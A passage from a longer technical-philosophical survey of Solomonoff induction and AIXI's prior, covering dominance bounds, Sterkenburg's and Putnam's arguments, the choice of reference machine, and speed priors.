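The bound is very loose for some data. In another of Hutter's examples, the data are one photograph repeated over and over, with a complexity of about a million bits, so the bound allows nearly a million errors. Hutter gives a sharper bound that accounts for what the predictor has already seen, and it allows only a few errors after the first copy.

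The assumption that μ is in the class needs support. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that the computable environments include essentially any conceivable natural environment. They rely on the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can carry out any precisely specified procedure. But this thesis is about procedures, so it doesn't show that nature is computable. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked in 1985 that, as far as he knew, nature did not share statisticians' computational limits.

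Hutter partially answers this by using dominance again. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is a number that no program can compute. Laplace's rule, a computable predictor with a short program, still learns to predict the coin well. The universal mixture loses at most a small constant more than Laplace's rule, so it also learns to predict the coin, and in general it fails only where every computable predictor fails.

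### Any positive weights will do

The derivation of dominance used only the fact that ν has a positive weight. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) gives the same error bound for any positive weights on any countable list of environments, with −log₂ w(μ) in place of K(μ). Sterkenburg notes that Solomonoff's proof establishes this version without changes.

Weights that favour complex environments therefore guarantee convergence too. Suppose an agent starts with the standard weights and swaps those of an environment with a 10-bit program and one with a 1,000-bit program. The limit on the summed squared error rises from about 3.5 to about 350 if the simple environment is the true one, and falls from about 350 to about 3.5 if the complex one is. In both cases, the predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. An agent could reverse the weights of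 a billion environments in the same way without losing convergence in any of them.

Simplicity therefore affects only the size of the bound for each environment. The standard weights guarantee fast learning in simple worlds and allow slow learning in complex ones, while the reversed weights do the opposite. To show that the standard weights are better, an advocate needs either a reason to expect simple worlds or a neutral way to compare the two sets of bounds.

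### Does simplicity do any work?

Many writers have nevertheless used these theorems to justify Occam's razor. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi write in their standard textbook that the theorems "show that compression is almost always the best strategy" for predictors of Solomonoff's kind. Sterkenburg reconstructs the argument from two premises. The first is that Solomonoff's predictors are the ones that prefer compressible sequences, and the second is that these predictors converge to the truth in essentially every case. It would follow that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth.

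Sterkenburg's objection depends on a representation theorem that Ian Wood, Sunehag and Hutter proved. They showed that varying the machine in the coin-toss definition of a prior over sequences gives exactly the same collection of priors as varying the weights in the mixture definition. The weights on Levin's class can be any that are positive and lower semicomputable.

A rough argument shows that choosing a reference machine is the same as choosing a set of weights. Given the weights, we can assign each environment of weight w a codeword of about −log₂ w bits, then build a machine that reads a codeword from coin tosses and uses the remaining tosses to generate data from that environment. The tosses spell out the codeword with probability about w, so the machine reproduces the mixture. Conversely, the first bits on a universal machine's tape select an environment, and the probability of those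 bits is the environment's weight.

The collection includes the reversed priors, because reversing the weights of a finite block of environments leaves the weights lower semicomputable. For each reversed prior, there is therefore a universal machine that produces it from fair coin tosses.

In 2017, Sterkenburg proved a more general version of the theorem, in which the coin need not be fair. Any computable source of random bits gives the same collection of priors, provided that no single infinite sequence has positive probability and that the codes the machines use do have positive probability. For example, the coin could land on 1 nine times in ten. Changing the coin but keeping the machine changes the prior, but a different machine gives the original prior with the new coin. With an unfair coin, the priors can no longer be interpreted in terms of short descriptions, even though they are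 the same priors.

Sterkenburg uses the theorem to restate the argument for Occam's razor. The predictors are exactly those that assume a lower semicomputable source and mix over all such sources with lower semicomputable weights. They converge to the truth when the source is in fact lower semicomputable. On this restatement, the argument shows that predictors making a certain assumption are reliable when it holds. The same is true of Bayesian mixtures over any countable class.

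Sterkenburg (2018) adds in *Universal Prediction* that reliability doesn't require a preference for compressible sequences, because some predictors dominate the whole class even though no universal machine generates them from coin tosses. According to the 2026 chapter, dominance explains why these predictors are reliable, and it is unclear what Occam's razor adds.

This conclusion is right about convergence, and it removes the most common mathematical argument for a simplicity prior. Sterkenburg leaves room for the reply that every valid proof contains its conclusion in its premises, yet can still be informative if it connects two ideas that looked different. If program length were a natural measure of simplicity, the link between simplicity and reliability might be informative in this way. Whether it is a natural measure depends partly on the invariance theorem, which shows that changing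 the reference machine changes K by at most a constant.

### Are these the best weights?

Hutter's reply concerns the size of the bounds. The 2007 paper says that the universal prior gives a better predictor than any other prior over a countable class. The proof compares weights of 2^(−K) with any rival set of lower semicomputable weights w′ whose total is at most 1. The rival weights yield a code in which each environment ν has a codeword of about −log₂ w′(ν) bits. One way to describe ν on the reference machine is to give a program for w′, which takes K(w′) bits, and then the codeword. The shortest program for ν cannot be longer than this description, so for some constant c

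K(ν) ≤ −log₂ w′(ν) + K(w′) + c

The left side is the universal prior's bound on its regret against ν, and the first term on the right is the rival's bound. The universal prior's bound can therefore exceed the rival's by at most K(w′) + c, which is the same for every environment. This amount is small if a short program can specify the rival weights.

But the rival's bound may still be much better for the true environment. Suppose the rival puts half its weight on one environment with a complexity of 1,000 bits. If that environment is the true one, the rival loses at most one bit more than a predictor that knows this, while the universal prior's bound is 1,000 bits. This is consistent with the theorem because specifying the rival's weights takes about 1,000 bits.

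The reversed priors also satisfy the theorem, because reversing a finite block changes each weight by at most a fixed factor. Their bounds are still the best up to a constant, though the constant is larger. If the block contains every environment with a program shorter than a billion bits, the constant grows by at most about a billion. Hutter describes constants of around 100, and perhaps even 2^30, as being of reasonable size, and 2^30 is slightly more than a billion. A prior could therefore reverse the simplicity ordering of every theory anyone has ever considered and still satisfy the theorem with a constant of reasonable size by Hutter's standard.

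The theorem does rule out some weights. Suppose a program lists all the environments in Levin's class, and the nth one gets a weight of 1/(n(n+1)). The environment at position 2^1000 then has a bound of about 2,000 bits. The universal prior's bound for the same environment may be only a few dozen bits, because a short program can compute the number 2^1000 and look up that position. The difference can be arbitrarily large further down the list.

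But a predictor with a worse bound can still predict about as well. The universal mixture is a member of Levin's class, so it appears somewhere in the rival's list. If it is at position one million, the rival gives it a weight of about one in a trillion, or 2^-40. By dominance, the rival's total loss on any sequence is at most 40 bits more than the universal mixture's. If the universal mixture's bound for the environment at position 2^1000 is 50 bits, the rival's loss in that environment is at most 90 bits, rather than 2,000.

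The same reasoning applies to every lower semicomputable mixture that gives each member of the class a positive weight, so each such mixture does at most a constant number of bits worse than any other. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* notes that this comparison does not depend on the particular weights and concludes that the standard weights seem "ultimately arbitrary".

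Hutter also argues from counting that no prior could do much better than the universal one across most strings of a given length. There are 2^100 strings of 100 bits, and the probabilities a predictor gives them cannot add up to more than 1. It can give only a small fraction of them a probability much above 2^(−100), so it must lose about 100 bits on most of them. But this limit applies equally to every predictor, and it gives no reason to prefer doing well on the strings that the reference machine happens to make simple.

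### Putnam's diagonal proof

The guarantees so far compare the mixture with computable predictors, but the mixture itself isn't computable. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that this is unavoidable. Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* describes Putnam's target as Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic, which sought a formula for how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Putnam required any such method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, and he showed that no method can meet both conditions.

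No method can satisfy both. The proof takes any computable predictor p and constructs a sequence that defeats it:

1. Before any data arrive, compute the probability that p gives to a 1.
2. If it is above one half, let the first bit be 0. If it is below one half, let the first bit be 1. In a tie, choose 0.
3. Give that bit to p, compute its probability that the next bit is a 1, and choose the second bit by the same rule.
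4. Continue in this way forever.

The sequence is computable, because the program for p and this short procedure are enough to generate it. Yet p gives each bit a probability of at most one half, so its predictions never converge to the truth. It loses at least one bit on every prediction, or at least 1,000 bits on the first thousand, while a predictor that follows the procedure loses nothing. (If a program can only approximate p's probabilities, the procedure can choose bits to which p gives at most, say, 0.6. The loss still grows without limit.)

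Laplace's rule is a simple example. After n bits with k ones, it assigns probability (k+1)/(n+2) to the next bit being 1. To defeat it, we make each bit the one with the lower assigned probability, choosing 0 in a tie. The probability of a 1 starts at one half, so the first bit is 0. It then falls to one third, so the second bit is 1, which brings it back to one half. Continuing this way produces the simple alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. A more sophisticated predictor would detect the alternation, but the same construction would produce a different sequence that it cannot learn.

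Putnam's proof also shows why a mixture over all computable environments cannot be computable. The mixture succeeds on every computable sequence because of dominance, and the proof shows that no computable predictor can do that. So no program can list all the computable environments and nothing else, along with their probabilities, since a program could then calculate the mixture from the list.

### Solomonoff and Levin's wider class

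Ordinary programs show how Levin's wider class can contain its own mixture. Suppose we could list exactly the programs that always halt, and one universal program could run any of them. Let f(i, x) be its result when it runs the ith program on input x. The program that takes x and returns f(x, x) + 1 would also always halt, so it should be on the list. But it can't be, because it differs from the ith program on input i, for every i. This contradiction disappears if the list also includes programs that may run forever. The new program can then be on the list, because when it is given its own number as input, it can run forever and there is no result to add 1 to.

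For predictions, the counterpart of a program that never halts is a machine that prints part of a sequence and then nothing more. The probabilities of the two possible next bits may then add up to less than 1, with the remainder being the probability that the sequence stops. These incomplete probability assignments are called semimeasures, and Levin's class consists of those that a program can approximate from below. With suitable weights, the mixture belongs to this class and dominates every member of it.

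Sterkenburg found this promising in 2016. The idea goes back to Hans Reichenbach, who argued in the 1930s that we cannot prove induction will succeed, but may be able to prove that it succeeds if any method does. If every possible method of prediction is at least lower semicomputable, then a lower semicomputable method that keeps up with all the others would be the best anyone could hope for.

The plan fails because predicting also requires a division. The probability of a 1 after data x is the ratio ξ(x1)/ξ(x). A program can approximate both ξ(x1) and ξ(x) from below, but raising the first estimate raises the ratio, while raising the second lowers it. The estimated ratio eventually converges to the right value, but at any finite stage it may be too high or too low, and no program can tell in general how far off it is, so the predictions are computable only in the limit.

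Jan Leike and Hutter first proved in 2015 that no method can approximate these predictions from below, meaning with estimates that approach the true value and never fall. Sterkenburg's shorter proof, a variation on Putnam's, assumes that a program can do this and derives a contradiction. We start by feeding the predictor 1s. An endless run of 1s is computable, so the predictor must at some point give the next 1 a probability above one half. The program will eventually find such a point, because its estimate there will rise above one half, and the true value can't be lower than the estimate. We then make the next bit a 0, to which the predictor gave a probability below one half. We feed it 1s again until the program finds another such point, and add another 0. Repeating this forever gives a computable sequence on which the predictions never converge, which contradicts the guarantee.

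Allowing every predictor that is computable in the limit does not help either. Putnam's construction also works against this larger class if it has an oracle that decides whether any given program halts. With stronger oracles, it works at every level of the standard hierarchy of uncomputable problems. None of these classes contains a predictor that succeeds wherever some member does, and Sterkenburg concluded in 2018 that "Putnam was right."

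An advocate can give up on computability, since nobody expects to run AIXI. The guarantee against computable predictors still holds for an agent with unlimited computing power. But Sterkenburg asks why one should then use Levin's class. A mixture over only the computable environments is simpler, its probabilities for the next bit always add up to 1, and it has the same kind of guarantee. The main reason for adding semimeasures was to make the mixture more nearly computable. If computability doesn't matter, one could also enlarge the class to include environments that only an oracle could compute. The theorems therefore don't determine which class or which weights to use.

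Any agent that someone could build must eventually stop calculating and make a prediction. If a program decides when to stop, the predictor is computable, so Putnam's construction defeats it on some computable sequence. Calculating for longer changes which sequences defeat it, but some always remain. Sterkenburg shows that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to the universal predictor for some universal machine and some limits on computation, so calling a predictor an approximation does not narrow the choice of method. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that, because computable predictors lose the long-run guarantee, advocates cannot rely on both computable approximations and eventual agreement between predictions from different reference machines. Choosing a prior for an agent that runs on a real computer therefore includes choosing some computable patterns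 that it will never learn.

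## Does the choice of reference machine matter?

Two agents can both weight environments by 2^(−K) and still start with different priors if they measure K on different reference machines. Advocates of AIXI reply that the difference never exceeds a constant and that enough data will remove it. Theorems support both replies, so the dispute is about which questions the theorems leave open and whether some machines are natural enough to settle them.

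### The invariance theorem

For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

where the subscript gives the machine on which the programs run.

The proof relies on each machine's ability to imitate the other. Since U is universal, there is a fixed string q such that U, given q followed by any program p, prints whatever V prints when given p alone. In effect, q is a compiler that lets U run programs written for V. If p is V's shortest program for x, then q followed by p makes U print x, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of q. V can also imitate U, using another string q′, which gives the same inequality with the machines swapped. The constant is the length of the longer compiler. Neither compiler depends on x, so one constant works for every string, and the same reasoning applies to environments.

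If c is 100 bits and the shortest program for x has a billion bits, the complexity of x on the two machines differs by at most one part in ten million. People who study very long strings can usually ignore this difference. In a prior, however, the constant appears in an exponent, so a difference of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

The constant in the theorem also depends on which two machines are being compared. No single constant covers all pairs, because one can always build a machine that differs more.

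### A machine built around one string

We can now work out how much K changes when a universal machine is modified to favour one record of coin tosses, as in an earlier example. Let s be the record of 1,000 fair coin tosses. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than 1,000 bits prints s on U. The modified machine, V, prints s and stops if the first bit of its input is 1. If the first bit is 0, V runs the rest of the input on U.

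V is still universal. The shortest program for the string s is 1 bit long on V, compared with about 1,000 bits on U, and the shortest program for every other string is exactly one bit longer on V than on U. The invariance theorem holds for this pair with a constant of about 1,000. The two compilers have very different lengths because running U's programs on V requires only a single 0, while running V's programs on U requires a full copy of s.

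In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller uses a machine of the same kind and points out that the theory gives no obvious way to judge one universal machine better than another.

The machines also lead to different predictions. After seeing the first 500 bits of s, an agent using V is almost certain what the other 500 will be, while an agent using U gives each of them roughly even odds of being 0 or 1.

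The guarantees for prediction don't count against V either. V's prior gives any data at least half the probability that U's prior does, so the agent using V loses at most one bit more in total than the agent using U. If the data turn out to be s, it loses about 999 bits fewer. By the standard of regret, V is at most slightly worse than U and could be much better, so anyone who thinks V is a bad choice must have some other standard in mind.

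### Natural machines

Rathmanner and Hutter call machines like V a "philosophical nuisance" that arises only in examples designed to cause trouble. They say a machine so strongly biased towards s would require previous knowledge of s, like a computer with one long arbitrary number wired into its hardware. They suggest using only natural machines, which don't make intuitively complex strings look simple.

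One proposed reference machine is assembly language, the low-level code that a processor runs. A programmer could design a language in which the command "print j" produces a long arbitrary string, but the compiled assembly code would still have to contain that string, so the trick would not shorten the program. This works only if assembly language is unbiased. But engineers designed it for tasks that people in this world wanted to do, and a prior is supposed to come before any experience of the world.

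They also offer a more formal test, based on Hutter's "short compiler assumption". Any two natural systems should each have a short program that can run everything written for the other. V fails this test against U because U's compiler for V is about 1,000 bits long. But the test is symmetric, so if we had started from V, we would have had to reject U. We can use the test to sort machines into groups with short compilers between them, but we can't use it to determine which group is natural. To do that, Rathmanner and Hutter measure compilers on an already agreed-upon reference machine. They admit that no such agreement exists and that looking for the most natural machine to fill this role is circular.

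This circularity is the first complaint in the mathematician Olle Häggström's blog post *Artificial intelligence and Solomonoff induction* (2013). If a machine is unbiased only by comparison with an agreed machine, someone has to choose the agreed machine, perhaps by comparing it with yet another. Häggström likens this to explaining the world's existence by a creator and leaving the creator's existence unexplained. Hutter declined to debate the matter on a blog and asked for any theory that held up better under comparable scrutiny. Häggström answered that one can show that a claimed solution is hollow without having another to offer. He is right that the test for bias is circular, though Hutter's request is fair for anyone who needs some prior.

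Rathmanner and Hutter fall back on the view that having a fixed reference point matters more than having the best one. That would make the prior a convention, though a harmless one if all the intuitively natural machines gave nearly the same answers. The short compiler assumption is meant to ensure that they do.

The choice of reference machine can matter even when the compilers between machines are short. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, the philosopher Sven Neth considers "gruesome" machines, named after a puzzle of Nelson Goodman's. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or blue and nobody has observed it yet. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to conflicting predictions about the next one. Whether "all emeralds are green" is simpler than "all emeralds are grue" depends on which words are basic in the language.

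We can build a gruesome machine G by inverting every bit that U prints after the tenth. The program that prints endless zeros on U prints ten zeros and then endless ones on G. A short piece of code that inverts every bit after the tenth lets U run G's programs, and the same code lets G run U's, since inverting a bit twice restores it. The compilers are therefore equally short in both directions. But after ten zeros, G's prior gives another 0 exactly the probability that U's prior gives a 1. If an agent using U is 95% sure that the zeros will continue, an agent using G is 95% sure that they will stop.

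### Weighting machines by how easily others imitate them

Müller tried to remove the choice of machine altogether. He started from the difference between the two compilers in the example of U and V. V can easily imitate U, but U can hardly imitate V. Perhaps unnatural machines are generally the ones that are hard for other machines to imitate, in which case they should get little weight.

He makes this precise with a random walk from machine to machine. After a machine reads one bit of input, it responds to the rest as some newly started machine would, so we can say that it has turned into that machine. At least one of the two possible bits always turns a universal machine into another universal machine or leaves it unchanged. The walk takes only such steps, and if both bits qualify, each has probability 1/2. A walk at V goes straight to U, because reading a 1 would turn V into a machine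 that can only print s. A walk at U reaches V only by reading about 1,000 particular bits, which has a probability of around 2^(−1000).

Suppose the walk had a stationary distribution, which is a set of probabilities for all the machines that adds up to 1 and doesn't change after another step. V's probability would be tiny. One could then define the probability of a string as its average probability across all universal machines, weighted by this distribution, without choosing a machine.

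Müller proves that no such distribution exists. He constructs an endless sequence of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. The machine Mₙ reads n bits. If they are all 0, it turns into U, and otherwise it turns into the next machine in the sequence. A walk at M₁ therefore has a chance of 1/2 of going to U, but at M₁₀ the chance is less than one in a thousand. The probability that it never goes to U at all is

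(1 − 1/2) · (1 − 1/4) · (1 − 1/8) · … ≈ 0.29

A walk from any universal machine can reach M₁, and each time it does, it has at least a 29% chance of moving along the sequence forever. In the long run, the probability of finding the walk at any given machine falls to zero. He compares the sequence to a computer virus because each machine produces slightly modified copies of itself.

The walk does have a stationary distribution on some smaller sets of machines. One example uses a chosen universal machine and a "reset" string, and admits only machines that start behaving like the chosen one whenever the reset string appears in their input. The walk therefore keeps returning to a slightly modified version of the chosen machine. But the weights depend on the choice of machine and reset string. With a four-bit reset string, the modified version gets at least a sixteenth of the total weight, whichever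 machine was chosen.

A further theorem shows that no such set can be the uniquely natural one. Any set of machines with a stationary distribution can be turned into another by applying the same computable rearrangement to everything the machines print, replacing each string with another. The new machines imitate one another exactly as the old ones did, so they also have a stationary distribution, but it assigns the old probabilities to different strings. Müller describes this as renaming the objects that the strings stand for. For example, one physicist might record the state of a box of gas by listing the particles' positions first, while another might list their velocities first. Neither format is the correct one, and changing between them rearranges the strings.

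He concludes that every attempt to eliminate the choice of machine must fail because of this ambiguity. The theorems cover only his own method, so they don't prove the general conclusion. But his argument for it is very convincing for any method that uses only the lengths of the compilers between machines, because renaming the outputs doesn't change those lengths. G is U with its outputs renamed, so no such method can prefer U to G. A method that separates them would need to consider something else, such as how the machines are built or what their outputs mean.

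### Counting small machines

*Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (Delahaye and Zenil, 2011) estimates the complexity of strings that are too short for compression software to measure. Delahaye and Zenil ran every Turing machine up to a certain size and counted how often each string came out, instead of choosing one universal machine and feeding it random programs. They measured a machine's size by its instruction table, which is part of how the machine is built.

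Their machines use two symbols, 0 and 1, and have up to four states plus a halting state. A machine's table specifies, for each combination of state and symbol, what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. With n states there are (4n+2)^(2n) possible tables, or 10,000 for two states and 11,019,960,576 for four. Each machine starts on a blank tape, and if it halts, its output is the stretch of tape it visited.

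Normally, nobody can be sure that a machine still running won't halt later. But for machines this small, mathematicians had already worked out the maximum number of steps a machine can take before halting. With four states the limit is 107 steps, so Delahaye and Zenil could stop any machine that went past it. The four-state experiment took about nine days on a laptop.

One-state machines output only the strings 0 and 1, each making up half of the outputs. With two states, 6,088 runs halt. The strings 0 and 1 each make up 32.8% of the outputs, and 00 makes up 8.34%. By the coding theorem, minus the base-2 logarithm of a string's probability on a universal machine equals the string's complexity, up to a constant. Applied to these frequencies, the theorem gives about 1.6 bits for 0 and 3.6 bits for 00. The four-state machines produced values for all 510 strings of up to eight bits and for some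 longer ones of up to sixteen.

In *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012), Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues extended the count to five states, covering more than 25 trillion machines. This gave complexity values for every string shorter than twelve bits and most strings of twelve to sixteen bits.

These tables are useful because they replace an unknown constant with actual numbers for short strings, where the constant matters most. But they also depend on choices. Delahaye and Zenil give their values for one standard format of Turing machine, and they say that using the coding theorem this way fixes a reference machine through its constant. They defend the result as the most natural one given their choices. The strings 0 and 1 come out equally often because the method treats either symbol as the blank, to avoid favouring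 one. Counting every machine table with the same number of states once also applies a principle of indifference to a particular way of writing those tables.

One could test whether such counts reveal something natural by comparing them across very different formats, such as other kinds of machine or other rules for reading the output. Close agreement would suggest that people's ideas of a simple machine are consistent with one another. It would not rule out a format that inverts every output bit after the third, because whoever ran the comparison would have to decide beforehand to leave that format out.

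### Averaging over machines

If no reference machine stands out, an agent could average over all of them, using a hyperprior (a prior over priors) to assign a weight to each machine's prior. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) proves that these averages form exactly the same class of priors as the individual machines do.

One half of the proof needs only addition. Suppose U's prior gives an environment a weight of 1/8, V's gives it 1/16, and the hyperprior splits its weight evenly between the two machines. The environment's average weight is then 3/32. Averaging over infinitely many machines also gives each environment a single positive weight. By the representation theorem of Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, the prior of some single universal machine already assigns those weights.

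The other half is more damaging to the idea, because averaging doesn't exclude any prior that an agent could have had by picking one machine. Every universal prior, including V's, is an average over all universal machines under some hyperprior. To construct the hyperprior for V's, we put almost all the weight on a machine whose prior is very close to V's and spread the rest over the others. We choose that machine so that the small difference between its prior and V's exactly cancels what the others contribute.

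The example of V shows that the choice of reference machine is now a choice of hyperprior. If the hyperprior gives V a weight of h, the average gives the string s a probability of at least h/2. For s to have a probability near 2^(−1000), h must be about that small too. One way to ensure this is to weight each machine by the length of its compiler on U, but that uses U as the reference machine again.

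Young accepts that the method depends on the hyperprior just as Solomonoff's depends on the machine. Young's aim is instead to describe ideal learning from a collection of separate sequences, with the data shifting weight from one machine to another. Young says the theorem also gives a partial answer to the problem of natural machines. If some group of machines is especially good for induction, its advantage must come from restricting the weights they may give, since arbitrary weights lead back to the full class.

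### Do data wash the choice out?

The most common defence is that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences. Rathmanner and Hutter argue this, and they suggest making the sequence long by treating all existing scientific knowledge as its first part. Any new problem then comes after an enormous amount of data, so the choice of machine should make hardly any difference.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two agents will almost surely come to agree if their priors give probability zero to exactly the same events. As they see more of the same data, their largest disagreement about any future event, including events that concern the whole infinite future, shrinks to zero. "Almost surely" means that each agent gives this outcome a probability of 1, although it fails on some exceptional sequences. Priors from different universal machines meet the condition (once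 adjusted so that their probabilities add up to 1) because each dominates the other.

So for each pair of machines, some amount of data will almost surely be enough, but no single amount is enough for all machines. Suppose the scientific record so far has 10^18 bits. We can build a machine like G that inverts U's output only after that point. Its compiler is still short, because 10^18 is easy to describe. An agent using this machine agrees with an agent using U about every bit of the record, then reverses U's probabilities for the next bit.

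The problem is much less serious for an agent that will go on predicting for a long time. Agents choose their machines before seeing the data, so nobody can place the inversion exactly where the record ends. The mistake would also be brief, since the agent's total extra loss cannot exceed the length of the compiler, which might be a few dozen bits. But neither point helps an agent decide whether to trust its next prediction, because everything it has observed is equally compatible with an inversion still to come. This defence also depends on informative data continuing to arrive, which an agent like AIXI can prevent by its own actions.

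Neth grants the defence for the sake of argument, but it covers only exact universal priors, which no program can compute. He argues that advocates cannot use it to defend computable approximations, because those need not converge.

Putnam's construction shows that every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two different approximations can give probability zero to different sequences. The condition in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem then fails. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart showed in 2018 that if one prior gives positive probability to something the other rules out, the first must also give some positive probability to polarisation, in which the same evidence drives the two agents towards complete disagreement.

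For example, one agent might be certain that the data come from a fair coin, while another gives probability one half to the fair coin and one half to endless zeros. If the data are all zeros, then after twenty bits the second agent gives odds of about a million to one against the coin, while the first still gives probability one half to a 1 on the next toss. The first agent remains certain that a 1 will eventually appear, and the second grows ever more confident that none will. The second agent initially gave this lasting disagreement a probability of one half.

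The approximations could differ because they start from different machines, or because they use different methods to approximate the same one. So finding the one natural machine would not be enough for an agent that has to compute its predictions. Requiring all acceptable approximations to rule out the same sequences would make them all exclude some computable patterns from the start. Solomonoff's method was attractive because it assumed nothing beyond computability.

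Another reply is that the agent's real prior is the uncomputable one and the approximation is only a tool for reporting it. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior in any meaningful sense, since whatever it represents and acts on seems to be computable. He leaves open what makes it true that an agent has one prior rather than another.

The dilemma shows only that approximations may disagree forever. If both mixtures give the true environment positive weight, dominance ensures that both learn to predict it, so their predictions of what happens next converge. They can keep disagreeing only if at least one of them leaves out the true environment. How often that would happen depends on which approximations people build and what the world is like.

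An ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power avoids the dilemma because it can use an exact universal prior. It can expect to agree eventually with any other ideal reasoner, whichever reference machines they started from. But the amount of data this takes has no general limit, because the choice of machines can make the constant in the invariance theorem arbitrarily large.

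## Do other measures of complexity have an equal claim?

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, they would still have to decide how to measure a program's complexity. AIXI's prior depends on a program's length but not on how long it runs. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, objects in *The Speed Prior* (2002) that this prior therefore gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute.

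### Charging for time

Levin proposed a complexity measure that adds a program's length to the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it runs, so doubling the running time increases the measure as much as adding one bit to the program.

In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber adapts a search method of Levin's into a procedure that runs every program in phases. In phase i, every program of length ℓ up to i bits runs from the beginning for 2^(i−ℓ) steps. A 10-bit program therefore gets one step in phase 10, two in phase 11 and 1,024 in phase 20. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, and a program first finishes in the phase that matches its Levin cost, rounded up. The procedure produces each computable sequence as quickly as the fastest program for that sequence, up to a constant factor.

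The Speed Prior gives phase i a probability of 2^(−i), then weights the programs within a phase by the usual 2^(−ℓ). Length thus counts twice, once through the phase and once through the weight. As Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) show in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, the prior probability of data x is, up to a constant factor,

Σ 2^(−2ℓ(p)) / t(p, x)

where the sum runs over the programs p that print x and t is the number of steps p takes to do so. They propose a variant that uses Levin's cost directly and replaces 2^(−2ℓ(p)) with 2^(−ℓ(p)).

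Suppose two programs print everything an agent has seen so far, then continue differently. One is 100 bits long and takes 2^80 steps, or about 38 million years at a billion steps per second. The other is 150 bits long and takes 2^10 steps, or about a microsecond.

| What the prior counts | 100 bits, 2^80 steps | 150 bits, 2^10 steps | More probable program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 100 | 150 | The shorter, by a factor of 2^50 |
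| Levin's cost | 180 | 160 | The faster, by a factor of 2^20 |
| Twice the length, plus log₂ of time (Speed Prior) | 280 | 310 | The shorter, by a factor of about 2^30 |

Levin's measure ranks the two hypotheses in the opposite order from length, while Schmidhuber's prior ranks them in the same order as length. So even people who agree that slow programs should be penalized for their running time can disagree about which hypothesis to believe.

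### Who would run the universe cheaply?

Schmidhuber's main argument for the Speed Prior concerns how worlds are generated. *The New AI* (2003) assumes that a machine generates our observations deterministically. Schmidhuber calls this stronger and more radical than Solomonoff's assumption, which requires only that the probabilities of observations be computable. Such a machine would plausibly have limited resources. Schmidhuber imagines a "Great Programmer" who wants to run all possible universes and sensibly chooses the fastest procedure. An observer inside one of these universes doesn't know which phase the procedure has reached, but later phases take more computation. Schmidhuber therefore postulates that everything the procedure cannot compute within time t has a total prior probability inversely proportional to t.

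The story implies that apparent quantum randomness comes from a short, fast program. It also implies that the universe has at most about a one in a thousand chance of lasting a thousand times longer than it has so far, provided that its later moments take about as long to compute as its earlier ones. Schmidhuber concedes that nobody can verify this.

The story is a weak reason for adopting the prior before seeing any evidence. It assumes a programmer, a shortage of computing time and a preference for efficiency, and an agent that has observed nothing has no grounds for assuming any of them. Solomonoff's coin tosses have the same problem if we take them literally, but they involve fewer assumptions.

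The postulate also doesn't single out one prior. Filan and colleagues prove that their variant has two properties that justify the name "speed prior": data that take longer than t steps to compute have a total probability of at most about 1/t, and programs much slower than the fastest one eventually contribute almost nothing. A prior that divides each program's weight by t² instead of t has both properties too. Limited resources justify penalising slow programs, but they don't determine how many bits of program length a given number of steps should count for.

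Levin's measure can also depend more on the choice of machine than length does. Schmidhuber specifies machines with several work tapes, because a machine with one tape may need n^2 steps to do what they do in n. That would turn 2^80 steps into 2^160 and add 80 bits to the slow program's complexity. When only length counts, changing the machine changes complexity by at most a fixed constant.

### What a speed prior can learn

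For fourteen years after Schmidhuber's 2002 paper, nobody had a general bound on how well a speed prior predicts. Such a bound is hard to prove because a program's weight keeps falling as it runs, so the mixture doesn't keep a fixed fraction of the probability that each program assigns to the data.

The loss is still small if the program is fast. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first n bits of the data in n² steps. The Levin-cost prior gives those bits a probability of at least 2^(−100)/n², so its log loss is at most 100 + 2 log₂ n bits. This bound is about 140 bits after a million observations and 180 after a trillion, while the universal prior's bound stays at 100.

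Filan and colleagues generalise this to environments whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. If the environment is deterministic, their predictor makes at most a logarithmic number of errors. If it is random, the predictor's extra loss over one that knows the true probabilities grows at most in proportion to √(n log n), so the extra loss per prediction shrinks to zero. For Schmidhuber's own prior, they prove the bound only for deterministic sequences and leave random ones open.

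These guarantees cover fewer worlds than Solomonoff's, but a program can compute the priors behind them. Computing Schmidhuber's prior takes time exponential in the length of the data, and computing the variant takes doubly exponential time. No program can compute the variant in polynomial time. If one could, Putnam's construction would produce a polynomial-time sequence that defeats the predictor. This would contradict the error bound, which guarantees that the predictor learns every such sequence.

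A computable prior has no advantage in itself for a reasoner with unlimited computing power. Hutter accordingly lists Levin's cost and the Speed Prior among the approximations to Solomonoff's "gold standard". Schmidhuber calls the Speed Prior "arguably the most plausible and natural" of the priors in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. Hutter and Schmidhuber are partly answering different questions, since an approximation only has to be useful, whereas Schmidhuber is making a claim about which worlds are likely.

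### Worlds that no program can print

Schmidhuber also went in the opposite direction and admitted more worlds than Solomonoff did. He considered machines that, unlike ordinary programs, can change digits they have already printed, as long as each digit eventually stops changing. The result is computable in the limit.

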